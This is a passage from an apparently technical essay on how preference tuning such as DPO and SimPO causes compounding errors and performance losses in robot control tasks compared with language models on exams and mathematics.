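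If tuning multiplies existing errors instead of adding new ones, the robot loses about as much as the language model. Doubling the error rate lowers the exam score from 85% to 70%. Doubling the robot's error rate per step lowers its success rate from 85% to about $0.85^2$, or 72%, because a robot that gets through 200 steps 85% of the time must already have a tiny error rate. Robots can also recover from some mistakes, while a model answering in a single word cannot. Feedback should therefore hurt most when tuning introduces new kinds of error or removes the ability to recover.

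Language models show a similar effect when they write long answers, since each word depends on those before it. Kim and colleagues' Llama model lost 2 to 3 points on its two multiple-choice exams and 8.6 points in mathematics, where one wrong step can make the solution wrong. Niu and colleagues' Llama model lost 6.0 points in general knowledge and 12.9 in mathematics after DPO. Accumulating errors would produce this pattern, but so would a change in writing style that doesn't affect multiple-choice answers.

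When failures occur in control, they are often severe. Success fell to 43% with SimPO on the obstacle task and to zero for the boats at high preference weights, whereas the worst skill in Yuan's experiment still succeeded 64% of the time. Mild losses seem to be missing from the robot studies. Feedback cannot explain their absence, because it should turn small changes in behaviour into larger drops in success. Either the changes were very small, or gains from the labels hid the losses, or the losses were in skills and situations that nobody tested.
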